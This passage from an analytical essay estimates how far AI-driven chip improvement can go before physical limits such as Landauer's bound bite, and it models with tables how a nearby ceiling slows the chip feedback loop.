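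The estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude is probably too high for ordinary circuits. First, a circuit made of irreversible gates loses information at every gate as well as in the final answer. Scaling up the 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe gives about 120 basic components for an 8-bit one. If each erased one bit, the room for improvement would fall to 5.4 orders of magnitude. Second, Ho and colleagues think that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. Together, these corrections leave room for 3.4 to 4.4 orders of magnitude of improvement.

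Whether the chip loop can accelerate depends on which of these ceilings applies, because acceleration needs at least two thousandfold jumps in effective compute. With software and spending fixed, a 200-fold improvement in chips provides less than one such jump, a gain of 3.4 to 4.4 orders of magnitude provides between one and two, and a million-fold improvement provides exactly two.

Reversible computing could go beyond Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it doesn't have to erase anything. The circuit also needs adiabatic hardware, which recovers the energy stored in its transistors and wires instead of releasing it as heat. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes this combination as the only way around the limit. Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their estimate because they say it would require a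 substantial redesign of today's devices.

Adiabatic circuits save energy by switching slowly, so a data centre would need more of them to do the same amount of work. This is uneconomical today because hardware costs ten times as much as electricity. It would become worthwhile if AI made chips so cheap that power was the main expense. The chip loop would then create demand for the technology that raises the loop's own limit.

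Software may have more room to improve than chips. Forethought's very uncertain estimate is that software can improve by at most about 12 orders of magnitude, based on comparing the computation used to train AI with the computation a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. If so, chips account for about a third of the 18 orders of magnitude available to the two loops together.

### Slowing down before the ceiling

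Progress wouldn't continue at full speed and then suddenly stop. As chips approach a ceiling, each improvement gets harder to find, and r falls. Under *GATE*'s rule, which slows growth as chips use up the orders of magnitude below the ceiling, the returns at any moment are

r = λ / (β + 1/ln(H_max/H))

where H_max is the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the extra term is tiny and r is close to λ/β. Near it, the extra term dominates. The next table uses the two parameter pairs from the earlier calculations of the chip loop, both of which give an r of about 5 when there is no ceiling.

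| Room left for improvement | r with λ = 1, β = 0.2 | r with λ = 0.4, β = 0.077 |
|---|---|---|
| A million-fold | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 200-fold | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 20-fold | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If λ is 0.4, r is below 1 while chips can still improve 20-fold, so the loop is already slowing down. If λ is 1, the loop keeps accelerating until chips can improve only about 3.5-fold more.

To see the size of this effect, suppose that AI takes over all chip research when chips are improving 37% a year, and that software and spending stay fixed. The table gives the years until chips are 100 times as good. These figures are calculated from the law of motion and are not published estimates.

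| | No delay or ceiling | One-year delay | Ceiling at 2,200-fold | Ceiling at 207-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, no acceleration | 12.4 | 12.4 | 19 | 29 |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.077 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 12 |
| λ = 1, β = 0.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

(If 37% is a year-on-year increase, the 12.4 years become 14.6.)

With λ at 1, the delay matters more than the ceiling, because the loop is fast enough that waiting a year would hold it back considerably. With λ at 0.4, a nearby ceiling matters more, because it cancels almost all of the gain from acceleration. A 100-fold improvement then takes 12 years, about as long as it would take at a steady rate with no ceiling. A low λ and a close ceiling are each compatible with an r of 5 in the historical data, but together they would make the chip loop little faster than steady progress.

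*GATE*'s rule may slow chip progress too early. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. If the ceiling is 200 times above the GB300, *GATE*'s rule implies that growth in performance per dollar should have slowed by about 40% over that period, unless research effort grew faster to compensate. The price data show no such slowdown. Either the ceiling on FLOP per dollar is much further away, or chips can keep improving at nearly full speed until they get close to it. In the second case, the first column of the table would be a better guide to the first 100-fold improvement, and the slowdown after it would be more abrupt.
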